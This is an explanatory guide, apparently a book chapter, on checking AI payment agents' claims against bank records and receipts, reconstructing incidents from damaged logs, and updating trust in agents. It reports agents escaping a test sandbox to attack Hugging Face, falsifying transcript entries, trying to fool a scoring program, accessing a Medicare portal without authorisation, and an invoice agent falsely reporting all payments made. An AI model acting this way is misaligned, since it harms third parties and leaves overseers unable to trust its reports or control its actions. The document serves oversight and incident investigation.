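| A gap in every surviving record | Someone lost the record, or the event never happened | Name the missing record and leave the claim undecided |

A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate before concluding that the agent did something wrong. *AS 1105*, the standard on evidence from the American audit regulator PCAOB, requires auditors to resolve any inconsistency between two sources and consider how it affects the rest of the audit. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn against reporting a violation when a permission is missing only because someone lost the log that would have held it. They would report the lost log as a separate record-keeping failure.

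### What the company finds

| Invoice | Approved amount | Agent's report | Successful receipts | Debits by Wednesday evening | Returns by Friday evening | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 others | $79,859.50 | 37 paid | 37 | 37 | 0 | Each paid once |
| INV-2329 | $2,150.00 | Paid | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never submitted |
| INV-2317 | $2,150.00 | Paid | 2 | 2 | 0 | Paid twice |
| INV-2291 | $1,840.50 | Paid | 1 | 1 | 1 | Paid and returned |
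| Total | $86,000.00 | 40 paid | 40 | 40 | 1 | 37 correct |

On Wednesday the company can already tell that the agent's report is false, because a complete bank record shows no transfer for INV-2329. But the records for INV-2291 look exactly like those for the 37 good payments, so even careful matching would not reveal the problem before the return arrives.

The return usually has to reach the company's bank by the opening of business on Friday (Nacha, *Proposed Modifications to the Rules*, 2026), so checking on Friday evening gives the bank some time to update the account.

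The return entry also contains a reason code. Nacha (2025) lists three common administrative reasons: a closed account, an account the bank can't find, and an account number in the wrong format. The payment for INV-2291 would come back with the code for a closed account, so the company would know that it needs new details from the supplier and that sending the money to the same account again would fail.

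The company now has to recover $2,150 from one supplier and pay two others a total of $3,990.50. Without the comparison, it would probably have learned of the unpaid invoices from the suppliers' reminders, and it might never have discovered the double payment.

### What a sample would miss

Checking only some of the invoices saves time. Let $N$ be the number of invoices, $K$ the number with a problem, and $n$ the number that the company picks at random and checks properly. The chance that the sample includes at least one problem is

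$$P = 1 - \frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}},$$

where the fraction is the share of all possible samples that contain only good invoices. With three problems among 40 invoices and a sample of ten, the company misses everything if all three problems fall among the 30 invoices it leaves out:

$$P = 1 - \frac{30 \times 29 \times 28}{40 \times 39 \times 38} \approx 0.59.$$

To reach 95%, the company has to check 25 invoices. Even then it probably won't find all three problems.

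| Invoices checked | Chance of finding at least one of the three | Chance of finding all three | Chance of finding the problem if there is only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 0.1% | 13% |
| 10 | 59% | 1% | 25% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| 25 | 95% | 23% | 63% |
| 40 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the company checked ten invoices and went on to the rest only if it found a problem, it would stop too early 41% of the time.

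These figures assume the company draws its sample from the approved list. If it drew from the 40 receipts instead, it could never pick INV-2329, which has no receipt. It could pick one of the two receipts for INV-2317, match it to a genuine invoice and a genuine debit, and pass it. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard from the audit regulator PCAOB, warns auditors that they can't detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. They have to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. That source is the approved list for unpaid invoices and the bank's list for unapproved payments, so a company that worries about both has to sample from each list.

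According to the same standard, an auditor can examine every item and still miss an error by using the wrong procedure. A company that checked all 40 invoices on Wednesday and then closed the file would miss the later return of INV-2291.

#### When checking everything is cheaper

Let $f$ be the share of invoices that have a problem, $d$ the average cost of missing one, and $c$ the cost of one check. Each check prevents an expected loss of $fd$, so checking pays if

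$$fd > c.$$

This is equally true of every invoice, so if checking one at random is worthwhile, the company should check them all.

If checking an invoice by hand takes three minutes and costs $1.50, and a missed problem costs $200 in late fees and time spent recovering money, checking every invoice is worthwhile when more than 0.75% of them go wrong. In Advani's customer-service tests, about 7% of success reports were false, roughly nine times that threshold, though nobody has measured the rate for payments.

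Software lowers $c$ further. Checking 40 invoices by hand takes two hours, and a simple script that compares the two lists might take about as long to write. With the script, the next batch takes almost no time to check. The PCAOB's evidence standard lists procedures that can be automated as one example of when an auditor might examine every item.

Sampling makes more sense for checks that need a person's judgement, such as comparing each invoice with a delivery note, and when the company wants to detect a common fault. If 300 of 4,000 invoices had a fault, a sample of 39 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only three did, the company would have to check more than 2,500 invoices for the same chance.

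### NabaOS: comparing claims with receipts automatically

Some systems compare an agent's claims with receipts before the user reads the answer. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, presented one called NabaOS, which works in four stages:

1. The runtime carries out a tool call and writes a receipt. The receipt holds the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and selected facts such as a sender's name. The runtime signs it with an HMAC whose key the model can't read.
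2. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier. It writes its answer and tags each claim with the kind of support it has, for example a direct result, an inference or an outside source. (The categories come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy.)
3. A program looks up the cited receipts and compares them with the claims. "You have five emails from Alice" fails if the receipt gives three results, and "no emails found" fails if it gives any.
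4. The user sees the answer with labels that range from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated answers. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained errors that Basu had inserted, with 200 answers for each of six kinds of error.

| Inserted error | Share that NabaOS caught |
|---|---|
| A reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
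| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
| A web address that the agent never visited | 78.4% |

It also flagged 4% of the correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. To check a web address, NabaOS fetches the page again, which takes longer and can fail if the site blocks the request. Fetching the page can't show that the agent read it, so a real page that the agent never opened could pass.

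#### How far to trust these figures

The inserted errors were easier to recognise than many real ones. Basu created them by altering correct answers, for instance changing "3 emails" to "5 emails", and several of the alterations affect exactly the details that the receipts record. Real misreports can be subtler, like GPT-5.6-terra's true but misleading statement that it had compiled every file. Basu acknowledges that real errors may differ from the inserted ones.

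NabaOS also relies on the model to supply correct tags. Claude models supplied tags in about 92% of answers, GPT-4 in 88% and open-weight models in 85%. NabaOS treats an untagged answer as unsupported, which is a safe default, but if a model tags its guesses as direct results, some of them can pass the check. This weakness mainly affects the figure for inferences, because the program can detect invented tool calls and wrong counts without the tags.

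The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. Basu gives an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six kinds of case average 87%, and with 200 cases of each kind the two figures should be equal. A single pass over 200 cases also can't produce a rate of 94.2%, which would be 188.4 cases. NabaOS also missed some invented tool calls, which is odd because looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail. Perhaps the program sometimes failed to find the claim in the text.

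Basu, the paper's only author, designed both the system and the test. The paper describes the code as open source but doesn't give its address, so readers can't repeat the test from the paper alone. The results are good evidence that comparing claims with receipts is fast and catches simple errors, but weak evidence of how many errors it would catch in real use.

According to the formula in the paper, each receipt's signature covers the hashes of the input and output but not the number of results or the selected facts. Someone who could edit the stored receipts could therefore change a count from three to five without invalidating the signature, and a checker would notice only by recomputing the count from the original output.

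NabaOS might well have passed the invoice agent's report, because 40 successful receipts appear to support "All 40 paid". If the agent had listed every invoice with its receipt, NabaOS could have caught INV-2329, which has no receipt. It would still have missed INV-2291, because that invoice's receipt didn't change when the money came back.

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports a similar limit for another automatic monitor. The monitor caught fabrications that left a trace in the tools' outputs but missed most of those based on incomplete data, because they agreed with what the agent had received. For example, if the bank's interface returned only the first 25 transfers without a warning, an agent could report in good faith that nobody had paid INV-2320, and the receipt would match its report.

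### When every record agrees and the payment is still wrong

Suppose the agent also maintains the company's file of supplier details. In September a fraudster posing as a supplier emails the agent a new account number, which the agent enters in the file. The approved list takes its account numbers from that file, so the manager approves the fraudster's account. In October the agent pays INV-2305 to that account.

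The agent's report, the receipt, the approved list and the bank's record now all show the same invoice, amount and account. The bank doesn't return the payment, because the account is real and open. Reconciliation therefore shows no discrepancy, even though the supplier hasn't been paid.

Better receipts would not help because, as *APEX* (2026) notes, an accurate receipt records whatever a tool returned, including malicious content. Hu and colleagues found a similar gap when they tested their own receipts. Their checks rejected all 144 receipts they had corrupted, for example by altering a quotation or the order of events. But the word-matching rule accepted all 16 claims that shared their source's wording but not its meaning.

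To catch this kind of error, the company needs a check designed for the task. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system that verifies the work of computer-operating agents, suggests how to find one. It checks each of the task's requirements separately, looking for evidence in the record of the agent's actions, on the current screen, or in stored files and databases. If the requirement is "the supplier has the money", the company's own records can't confirm it, because they all repeat the account number that the agent entered.

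The company can instead compare each account number on the approved list with the one it used for that supplier before the agent took over the file. If an account number has changed, someone should phone the supplier, using the phone number in the signed contract rather than one from the email. The company should ideally do this before it pays. If it checks on the day of the payment, its bank may still be able to recover the money, whereas the supplier's payment reminder might not arrive for weeks.

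## Reconstructing events from damaged or conflicting logs

Reconciliation works well when most of the records survive. After a crash or a break-in, some are missing and others contradict each other. Suppose the operator's server fails on Tuesday morning while the agent is paying the 40 invoices, and only 26 receipts survive. The bank's list still shows which suppliers the agent paid. But the company wants to know what else the agent did, and the operator's log is blank for part of the morning.

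An investigator would

1. save every record before it expires or somebody overwrites it,
2. rank the sources by how independent they are of the agent,
3. put all the times on one clock,
4. join the entries that describe the same event,
5. mark the periods that no record covers,
6. state a level of confidence for each finding.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face led to a large-scale reconstruction. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies reconstructed what had happened, and OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records.

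*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes that outside investigation. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research group that tests AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, they studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other on an improvised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

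### What each source supplied

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Much of the detail came from a rented machine, belonging to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI, that the agents had taken over and used as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that machine and then matched them with its own platform logs.

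| Source | What it supplied | Who controlled it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs from the rented machine | Commands, and answers submitted to OpenAI's test | The agents, in practice | Hugging Face retrieved only some of them |
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Activity on its dataset servers and its API | Hugging Face | They cover only what reached Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's transcripts | Each agent's actions and written reasoning | OpenAI | Most lack a small part of the run |
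| The message board | Messages and files exchanged by agents | OpenAI, but the agents could write to it | Agents also communicated elsewhere |
| An outside storage account | Credentials and results that agents had saved there | A user of the storage service, but the agents had access | It holds only what agents chose to save |

### Saving the records

OpenAI's test system sometimes reset an agent's workspace, which unintentionally wiped the latest part of its transcript. Wijk and colleagues think this is one reason most of the transcripts are incomplete.

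Stopping an attack can destroy evidence too. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down programs its agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and began rebuilding the affected systems. These were sensible steps, but reinstalling a machine erases any logs stored on it, so an investigator needs a copy first.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company preserved the storage of a compromised server on 5 July, after an earlier episode. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises a conference talk in which OpenAI described deleting the agents' messages at about that time. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI copied the storage before it deleted anything.

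The date of a copy also affects how trustworthy it is. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that hosted it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

For the invoices, the company should ask the operator to copy the failed server's disk before anyone restarts it. The company should then save the other records, starting with those that expire soonest, and send a hash of each copy to an outsider.

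### Ranking the sources

The investigator asks whether the agent could have written or erased each source, and then whether the operator could have. For the invoices, the investigator trusts the bank's list most, then the operator's receipts, and the agent's own report least.

By this test, Hugging Face's most detailed source was also one of its weakest, because the agents had administrator rights on the rented machine and could have invented lines in its log. Matching that log against the platform logs made up for much of this weakness, because a matching entry in the platform logs is much harder to fake.

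That check was less useful for the early part of the campaign. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* put 4,914 actions, or 28%, on 9 and 10 July. The agents had not yet entered Hugging Face's production systems, so its logs could confirm only the actions that touched its public services.

OpenAI's transcripts rank above the rented machine's log as evidence because OpenAI's own system recorded them. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, all apparently as small-scale tests.

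The published accounts also depend on each other. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction. OpenAI's report drew partly on the work of Wijk and colleagues, who received their data from OpenAI. Even if all three accounts agree on a point, it may come from a single record.

### Putting everything on one clock

Suppose the operator's clock was wrong on Tuesday. The investigator can measure the error from payments that appear in both the surviving receipts and the bank's records. If $r_i$ is the time on the receipt for payment $i$ and $b_i$ is the bank's time, the estimated error is

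$$\hat d = \mathrm{median}(r_i - b_i).$$

If three payments give differences of 242, 243 and 245 seconds, the operator's clock was about 243 seconds fast, and the investigator subtracts that from every time in the operator's log. The spread of a few seconds remains as uncertainty, so the investigator can't tell which of two events came first if they are only a second apart on different systems. Comparing the first and last payments can also show whether the clock drifted during the day.

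OpenAI's transcripts included approximate start and end times for each run but no times for the actions in between. Wijk and colleagues estimated those times and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Their estimate for one event was still implausibly early. They concluded that its time or position in the transcript was wrong, or that they had misread the event.

Human accounts can also disagree about time. Willison's timeline puts OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face on 16 July, but OpenAI's report puts it on 17 July. The report is probably right, since it specifies that the contact came the day after Hugging Face's public announcement, though checking the original message would settle the date.

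The first entry in a log may not mark the start of the event. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first action Hugging Face recovered took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's records, however, show agents reaching the internet on 8 July. Dubach adds that Hugging Face had to correct its description of how long the attack lasted, because the recovered actions span about four and a half days but the agents were inside its systems for only part of that time.

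### Joining events across systems

For most of the invoices, the bank's transfer number links a receipt to a bank entry. OpenAI and Hugging Face had not agreed beforehand on an identifier that would link their records in this way, and until 20 July each was investigating its own incident.

That day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files its agents had saved in the outside storage account, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. This suggested a connection but didn't prove one, because two different attackers can steal the same credential. Hugging Face then reported that it had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its investigation. Two unrelated attacks would be very unlikely to share the credentials, the server name and the storage account.

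### Measuring what is missing

An investigator can estimate how much of a damaged log survives by checking it for a sample of events from another source. If the bank lists 40 transfers and only 26 have receipts, 65% of the receipts for those transfers survive.

Wijk and colleagues did something similar with the message board. For their second draft, they had about 285 transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random, found that 15 concerned the attack, and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each of those 15. They found it for only three messages. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found it for six, so the first search had missed some.

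With a sample of 15, three matches are compatible with anything from about 4% to 48% coverage. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them. The usual margin of error for a share $p$ in a sample of $n$ is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{300}} \approx 0.05,$$

which gives a range of about 20% to 30%. Allowing for matches that its search had missed, OpenAI put the coverage at roughly 30%. The researchers had therefore been drawing conclusions from less than a third of the relevant activity.

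OpenAI responded by collecting a larger set. Wijk and colleagues repeated the test and estimated that the new set held a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But the test starts from messages, so it can't detect an agent that took part without posting one.

#### Marking the gaps

A gap in one log matters less if another log covers the same period. Suppose Tuesday's crash also stopped the firewall from logging for ten minutes, although it continued to pass traffic:

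| Time | Operator's log | Bank's records | Mail trace | Firewall log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00–10:20 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10:20–10:30 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 10:30–10:45 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 10:45–11:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company can account for every payment from the account and every email from the agent's mailbox. But nobody recorded what other connections the agent made between 10:20 and 10:30, and the investigator's report should give those times.

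The Hugging Face reconstructions have larger gaps. Hugging Face deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted material the agents left behind. An unknown share of OpenAI's transcripts end too early. Many agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Their investigation covered events only through 13 July, although agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems until 19 July.

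### Using language models to read the logs

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how a language model sorted the company's security alerts and helped detect an attack. Staff then ran AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events to build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. They estimate that this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems. A company that expects to investigate incidents should test such a model in advance.

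Wijk and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI provided free of charge. They used about $400,000 worth of it, or roughly $300 per transcript, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. But some of the analysis was wrong. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to take the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and it described one plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear.

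Using GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis was a weakness, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running the same model. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have. A second model from another company would have been a useful check. An investigator can also require the model to quote the log entry behind each finding, so a simple program can confirm that the entry exists. If the task involves only 40 invoices, a person can read the whole log.

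### Stating confidence for each finding

The strength of the evidence varies a great deal within one investigation, so a single verdict on the whole report is of little use. The main findings about the Hugging Face incident could reasonably be rated like this:

| Finding | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Both companies' records, with three shared identifiers | Very high |
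| The agents took about 17,600 actions | Incomplete logs | High as a minimum, unknown as a total |
| They mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | Their messages and written reasoning, read largely by a model | Moderate |
| No agent managed to rewrite the earlier part of its transcript by 13 July | A search that found no case | Moderate, since a success might leave no trace |

The accounts differ on the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the answers to OpenAI's test. Wijk and colleagues could read the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, and concluded that most wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. Their evidence is better, although an agent's written reasoning may not reveal everything that influenced it.

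Early statements tend to be too confident. On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had analysed the "full attacker action log". Its later timeline refers only to the actions the company could recover.

### Who controls the investigation

OpenAI set the dates the outside researchers could examine and supplied all their data. The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI requested. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had been adequate. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30.

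Wijk and colleagues disclose all this and defend the result. They took no payment except free use of the model. OpenAI invited them back twice, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them question nine of its researchers. They state at the start of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

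Critics object to calling the report independent, because a company that can edit a report and refuse access next time has power over its investigators even if it never threatens to use it. Some would prefer a body like the American agency that investigates plane crashes, with a legal right to the evidence and full control over what it publishes. Others complain that the scope was too narrow, or that the researchers had to rely on a model that had taken part in the attack. Some of the harshest critics still praise the researchers, and object only to the terms they worked under.

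The critics are right that this investigation was not independent in the way plane crash investigations are. But OpenAI's control weakens some findings more than others. The company had no obvious reason to exaggerate how many of its agents joined an attack, so that finding is fairly safe. Its control is a bigger problem for questions that nobody was allowed to ask, and for findings that something didn't happen. Tracing messages showed that the transcripts covered most of the board, but OpenAI had supplied both the board and the transcripts. A sample from Hugging Face's logs would be a stronger test.

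The company with 40 invoices can avoid much of this dispute by settling the terms in its contract with the operator. The contract should give the company access to the logs and let it choose the investigator and set the questions. The operator could still remove genuine secrets from the published report, as long as the report marks each removal.

### What the platform and the operator can each know alone

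| Question | The platform alone | The operator alone |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do on the platform? | Yes, if it kept the logs | Yes, where the transcripts are complete |
| Which model and company were behind it? | Usually not | Yes |
| Why did it act? | Only by inference | Partly, from its instructions and written reasoning |
| What was the damage? | It is best placed to tell | Only what the agent's own records reveal |
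| Where else did the agent go? | No | Yes, where it kept records |

In its first announcement, Hugging Face correctly said that AI agents had carried out the attack, but it didn't know which model they ran on. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alarm about related activity on 27 June, and staff had traced it to the same kind of test but decided not to stop the run. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved.

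#### The Medicare portal

Sometimes the platform notices nothing. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to files on an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is investigating why its systems failed to detect this. OpenAI came across it only while reviewing older activity after the Hugging Face incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on press reports and OpenAI's own account, gives these dates:

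| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gains access | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI discovers it | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency concerned | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency informs the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cyber security | 89 |
| 22 September | The agency asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

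A platform can lose its evidence during a delay like this. If the portal kept logs for 90 days, the default for several common services, the entries for 18 June would have expired on 16 September. The agency would have had less than a week after OpenAI's email to save the entries, and they would have been gone by the time it asked for details.

OpenAI says its review found no evidence of access to patient records. That may well be true, but the finding relies on the operator's records, and the portal's logs would be the best way to confirm it.

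OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. To start saving logs, a platform needs only the time of the access, the address the agent reached and any account name it used. The company could require its operator to send those three facts to a named person, instead of a general inbox, within a day of discovering an unexplained action, and to send the full explanation later.

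## Revising trust in the agent after the check

Before the agent pays November's invoices, the company has to decide how much the agent may spend, which payments need approval and how closely to check the work. October's findings help with these decisions, and probability theory can turn those findings into estimates.

### What one receipt is worth

The *odds* of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 90% chance means odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable a piece of evidence $E$ is if the claim is true than if it is false:

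$$\frac{P(\text{paid}\mid E)}{P(\text{unpaid}\mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{paid})}{P(\text{unpaid})} \times \frac{P(E\mid \text{paid})}{P(E\mid \text{unpaid})}.$$

Suppose the agent reports that it has paid an invoice, and the company thinks such reports are true 90% of the time. All the inputs here are invented, though 90% is close to the share of success reports that were true in Advani's customer-service tests, about 93%. If a receipt exists for 99% of paid invoices and 5% of unpaid ones, finding a receipt has a likelihood ratio of 99/5, or 19.8. It raises the odds that the invoice was paid from 9 to 1 to about 178 to 1, or a 99.4% chance.

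| Evidence | Probability if paid | Probability if unpaid | Likelihood ratio | Chance of payment afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report alone | | | | 90% |
| Report and a receipt from a signer that observes the payment request | 99% | 5% | 19.8 | 99.4% |
| Report and a receipt from a signer that merely repeats the agent | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 90.4% |
| Report and good receipt, but no bank debit on the same day | 60% | 99.9% | 0.60 | 99.1% |
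| Report and good receipt, but no bank debit after three days | 2% | 99.9% | 0.02 | 78% |

The two kinds of receipt are equally common when the agent has paid. They differ in value as evidence because a signer that repeats what the agent says also signs for most payments that were never made.

A missing debit is weak evidence of nonpayment on the day of the payment, but strong evidence after three days. If there is a 78% chance that the invoice was paid, and an unpaid invoice costs $200 in late fees and staff time, the expected loss is $44, which is more than a call to the bank costs.

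That 78% depends heavily on how often unpaid invoices have receipts, which nobody has measured. If 20% of unpaid invoices had receipts instead of 5%, the chance that the invoice was paid would be 47% after three days without a debit. The company should repeat the calculation with several plausible rates and see whether its decision changes.

A debit that appears is much better evidence than a receipt. With the same inputs, a debit is visible after three days for 98% of paid invoices and 0.1% of unpaid ones, a likelihood ratio of 980. Without any receipt, it would raise the original 90% probability of payment to 99.99%.

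### Two records from one source

Suppose the operator also sends a monthly summary, which its software compiles from the receipts. Once the company has the receipt, the summary's likelihood ratio is 1, because the summary would contain the payment whether or not the receipt was right. If the company treated the summary as new evidence and multiplied the odds of payment by 19.8 again, it would wrongly lower its estimate of the chance of an unpaid invoice from one in 179 to about one in 3,500.

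For a further record $E_2$, the correct ratio takes the earlier record $E_1$ into account:

$$\frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{paid})}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{unpaid})}.$$

Two records that share some of their faults are stronger evidence than one record alone, but weaker than two independent records. Suppose the operator's gateway keeps its own log, which has an entry for 99% of the paid invoices that have receipts, but 80% of the faults that produce a misleading receipt also produce a misleading log entry. A log entry then has a ratio of 99/80, or about 1.2, and raises the chance of payment only from 99.4% to 99.5%. A useful test is whether one fault, or one dishonest person, could have produced both records.

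Shared faults also matter across invoices. If each of 40 invoices has a 99.4% chance of being paid and their errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are paid is about 80%. If one broken signer could affect the whole batch and each invoice's chance stays the same, the expected number of unpaid invoices doesn't change, but the company would tend to see more batches paid in full and a few with many unpaid invoices.

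### The agent's record over many invoices

To estimate how reliable the agent is in general, the company can use a *Beta distribution*, which describes uncertainty about an unknown success rate. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, used it to rate buyers and sellers in online marketplaces. Beta(1,1) treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $r$ good results and $s$ bad ones, the distribution becomes Beta($r+1$, $s+1$), and its mean is

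$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

In October, the agent paid INV-2317 twice and never paid INV-2329, and the bank returned its payment for INV-2291. If the company doesn't blame the agent for the return, the agent has 38 good results and two bad ones. These results update a Beta(1,1) prior to Beta(39,3), which has a mean of 92.9%. Counting the return against the agent would lower the mean to 90.5%.

Checking forty invoices leaves a lot of uncertainty about the agent's true success rate. Under Beta(39,3), there is a 95% chance that it lies between 83.5% and 98.5%. The expected success rate is around 93% per invoice, but the chance that the next 40 all go right is only about one in eight.

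The starting point matters less as results accumulate. If the company had begun with Beta(9,1), which has a mean of 90%, the October batch would have raised the mean to 94%.

The model treats the two bad results as independent, but both came from the runtime's retry. If the operator fixes the retry, neither error should recur, and the agent will be better than its October record indicates.

### What sixty clean checks show

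Suppose a different agent has no earlier history and passes sixty checks in a row. This doesn't show that it never fails. If its failure rate is $f$ and each check finds a share $D$ of failures, the chance of sixty clean results is $(1 - Df)^{60}$. The upper bound with 95% confidence is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$f = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/60}}{D}.$$

With perfect checks, the bound is about 4.9%. If the checks catch only 60% of failures, it is 8.1%.

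| Clean checks in a row | Bound if checks catch every failure | Bound if checks catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 23.2% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.17% |

In the earlier example, checking an invoice by hand was worthwhile if more than 0.75% of invoices went wrong. The company would need about 400 checks that found no errors, or ten months of checks at 40 invoices a month, to be confident that the rate was below that.

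The company can estimate $D$, the share of errors a check catches, by planting some errors itself. If it slips ten faulty invoices into a bookkeeper's pile and the bookkeeper finds six, $D$ is roughly 60%. Checks can also raise false alarms, so the company should investigate each alarm before recording a failure.

To estimate how often the agent fails, the company has to check a random selection of invoices. If it checks mostly invoices that look suspicious, it will find more errors but overestimate the failure rate. It can still check suspicious invoices separately, as long as it leaves those checks out of the estimate.

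### Deciding whose record should change

An error can come from the agent, the operator's software, the signer, the bank or the company itself. If the company blames the agent for every error, it may replace the agent and keep the runtime that sent a payment twice.

| Finding | Whose record it affects |
|---|---|
| INV-2317 paid twice | The operator, because its runtime resent the request without an idempotency key; also the agent, which didn't notice two acceptances for one invoice |
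| INV-2329 never submitted | The agent, which counted acceptances instead of invoices |
| INV-2291 returned | Whoever maintains the supplier's account details |
| "All 40 paid" | The agent, for reporting a payment it hadn't made |
| 40 receipts, each matching a debit | The signer, which gets credit for 40 accurate records |

The operator's runtime signs the receipts, so the same program has a good record for its receipts and a bad one for its retries. Starting from a Beta(1,1) prior, 40 accurate receipts raise the signer's mean estimated accuracy to 97.6%. The company can rely more on the signer's next receipt even though it now relies less on the agent's reports.

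Sometimes the evidence doesn't show who was at fault. Jøsang and Ismail allow a single result to count as partly good and partly bad. If a receipt has no matching debit after three days, the company could give the signer 0.78 of a good result and 0.22 of a bad one. The company would replace this rough entry once the bank explains what happened.

### Separate scores for doing the work and reporting it

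The company should also give the agent itself separate scores for *competence*, the share of invoices it handles correctly, and *honest reporting*, the share of its failures that it discloses. The second score doesn't depend on intent, because a false report misleads the company even when it is a mistake, as it was here.

In October the agent had two failures and disclosed neither. Starting from Beta(1,1), its reporting score is Beta(1,3), with a mean of 25%. This is very weak evidence, since the 95% range runs from 1% to 71% and both failures came from one episode. A competent agent fails rarely, so its reporting score takes a long time to become precise. The company can speed this up by giving the agent test invoices that it can't pay, such as one with a missing account number, and seeing what it reports.

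An agent that fails more often can be the better choice if it reports its failures. Suppose a hidden failure costs $200 and a reported one costs $20, because someone can fix it the same day. In a batch of 40 invoices, an agent that fails on 5% and hides every failure costs the company $400, while one that fails on 15% and reports every failure costs $120.

The two scores also call for different remedies. Disclosed failures suggest giving the agent better tools or easier work, whereas hidden failures mean its work needs more checking. If the company penalises both kinds equally, the operator has no reason to build an agent that admits its failures and may gain from building one that hides them.

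### When past results stop being a guide

#### After a model update

A vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the new model may behave differently. Jøsang and Ismail use a *forgetting factor* $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 to give old results less weight. Each time a new result $r_i$ arrives, the previous total shrinks:

$$R_i = \lambda R_{i-1} + r_i.$$

Their example has 25 good results followed by 25 bad ones. Without forgetting, the estimate ends at 50%. With $\lambda = 0.9$, it ends at 14%. But forgetting also limits how high the estimate can go. At that $\lambda$, the total can never exceed the equivalent of ten results, so even a perfect agent can't reach an estimate above 91.7%.

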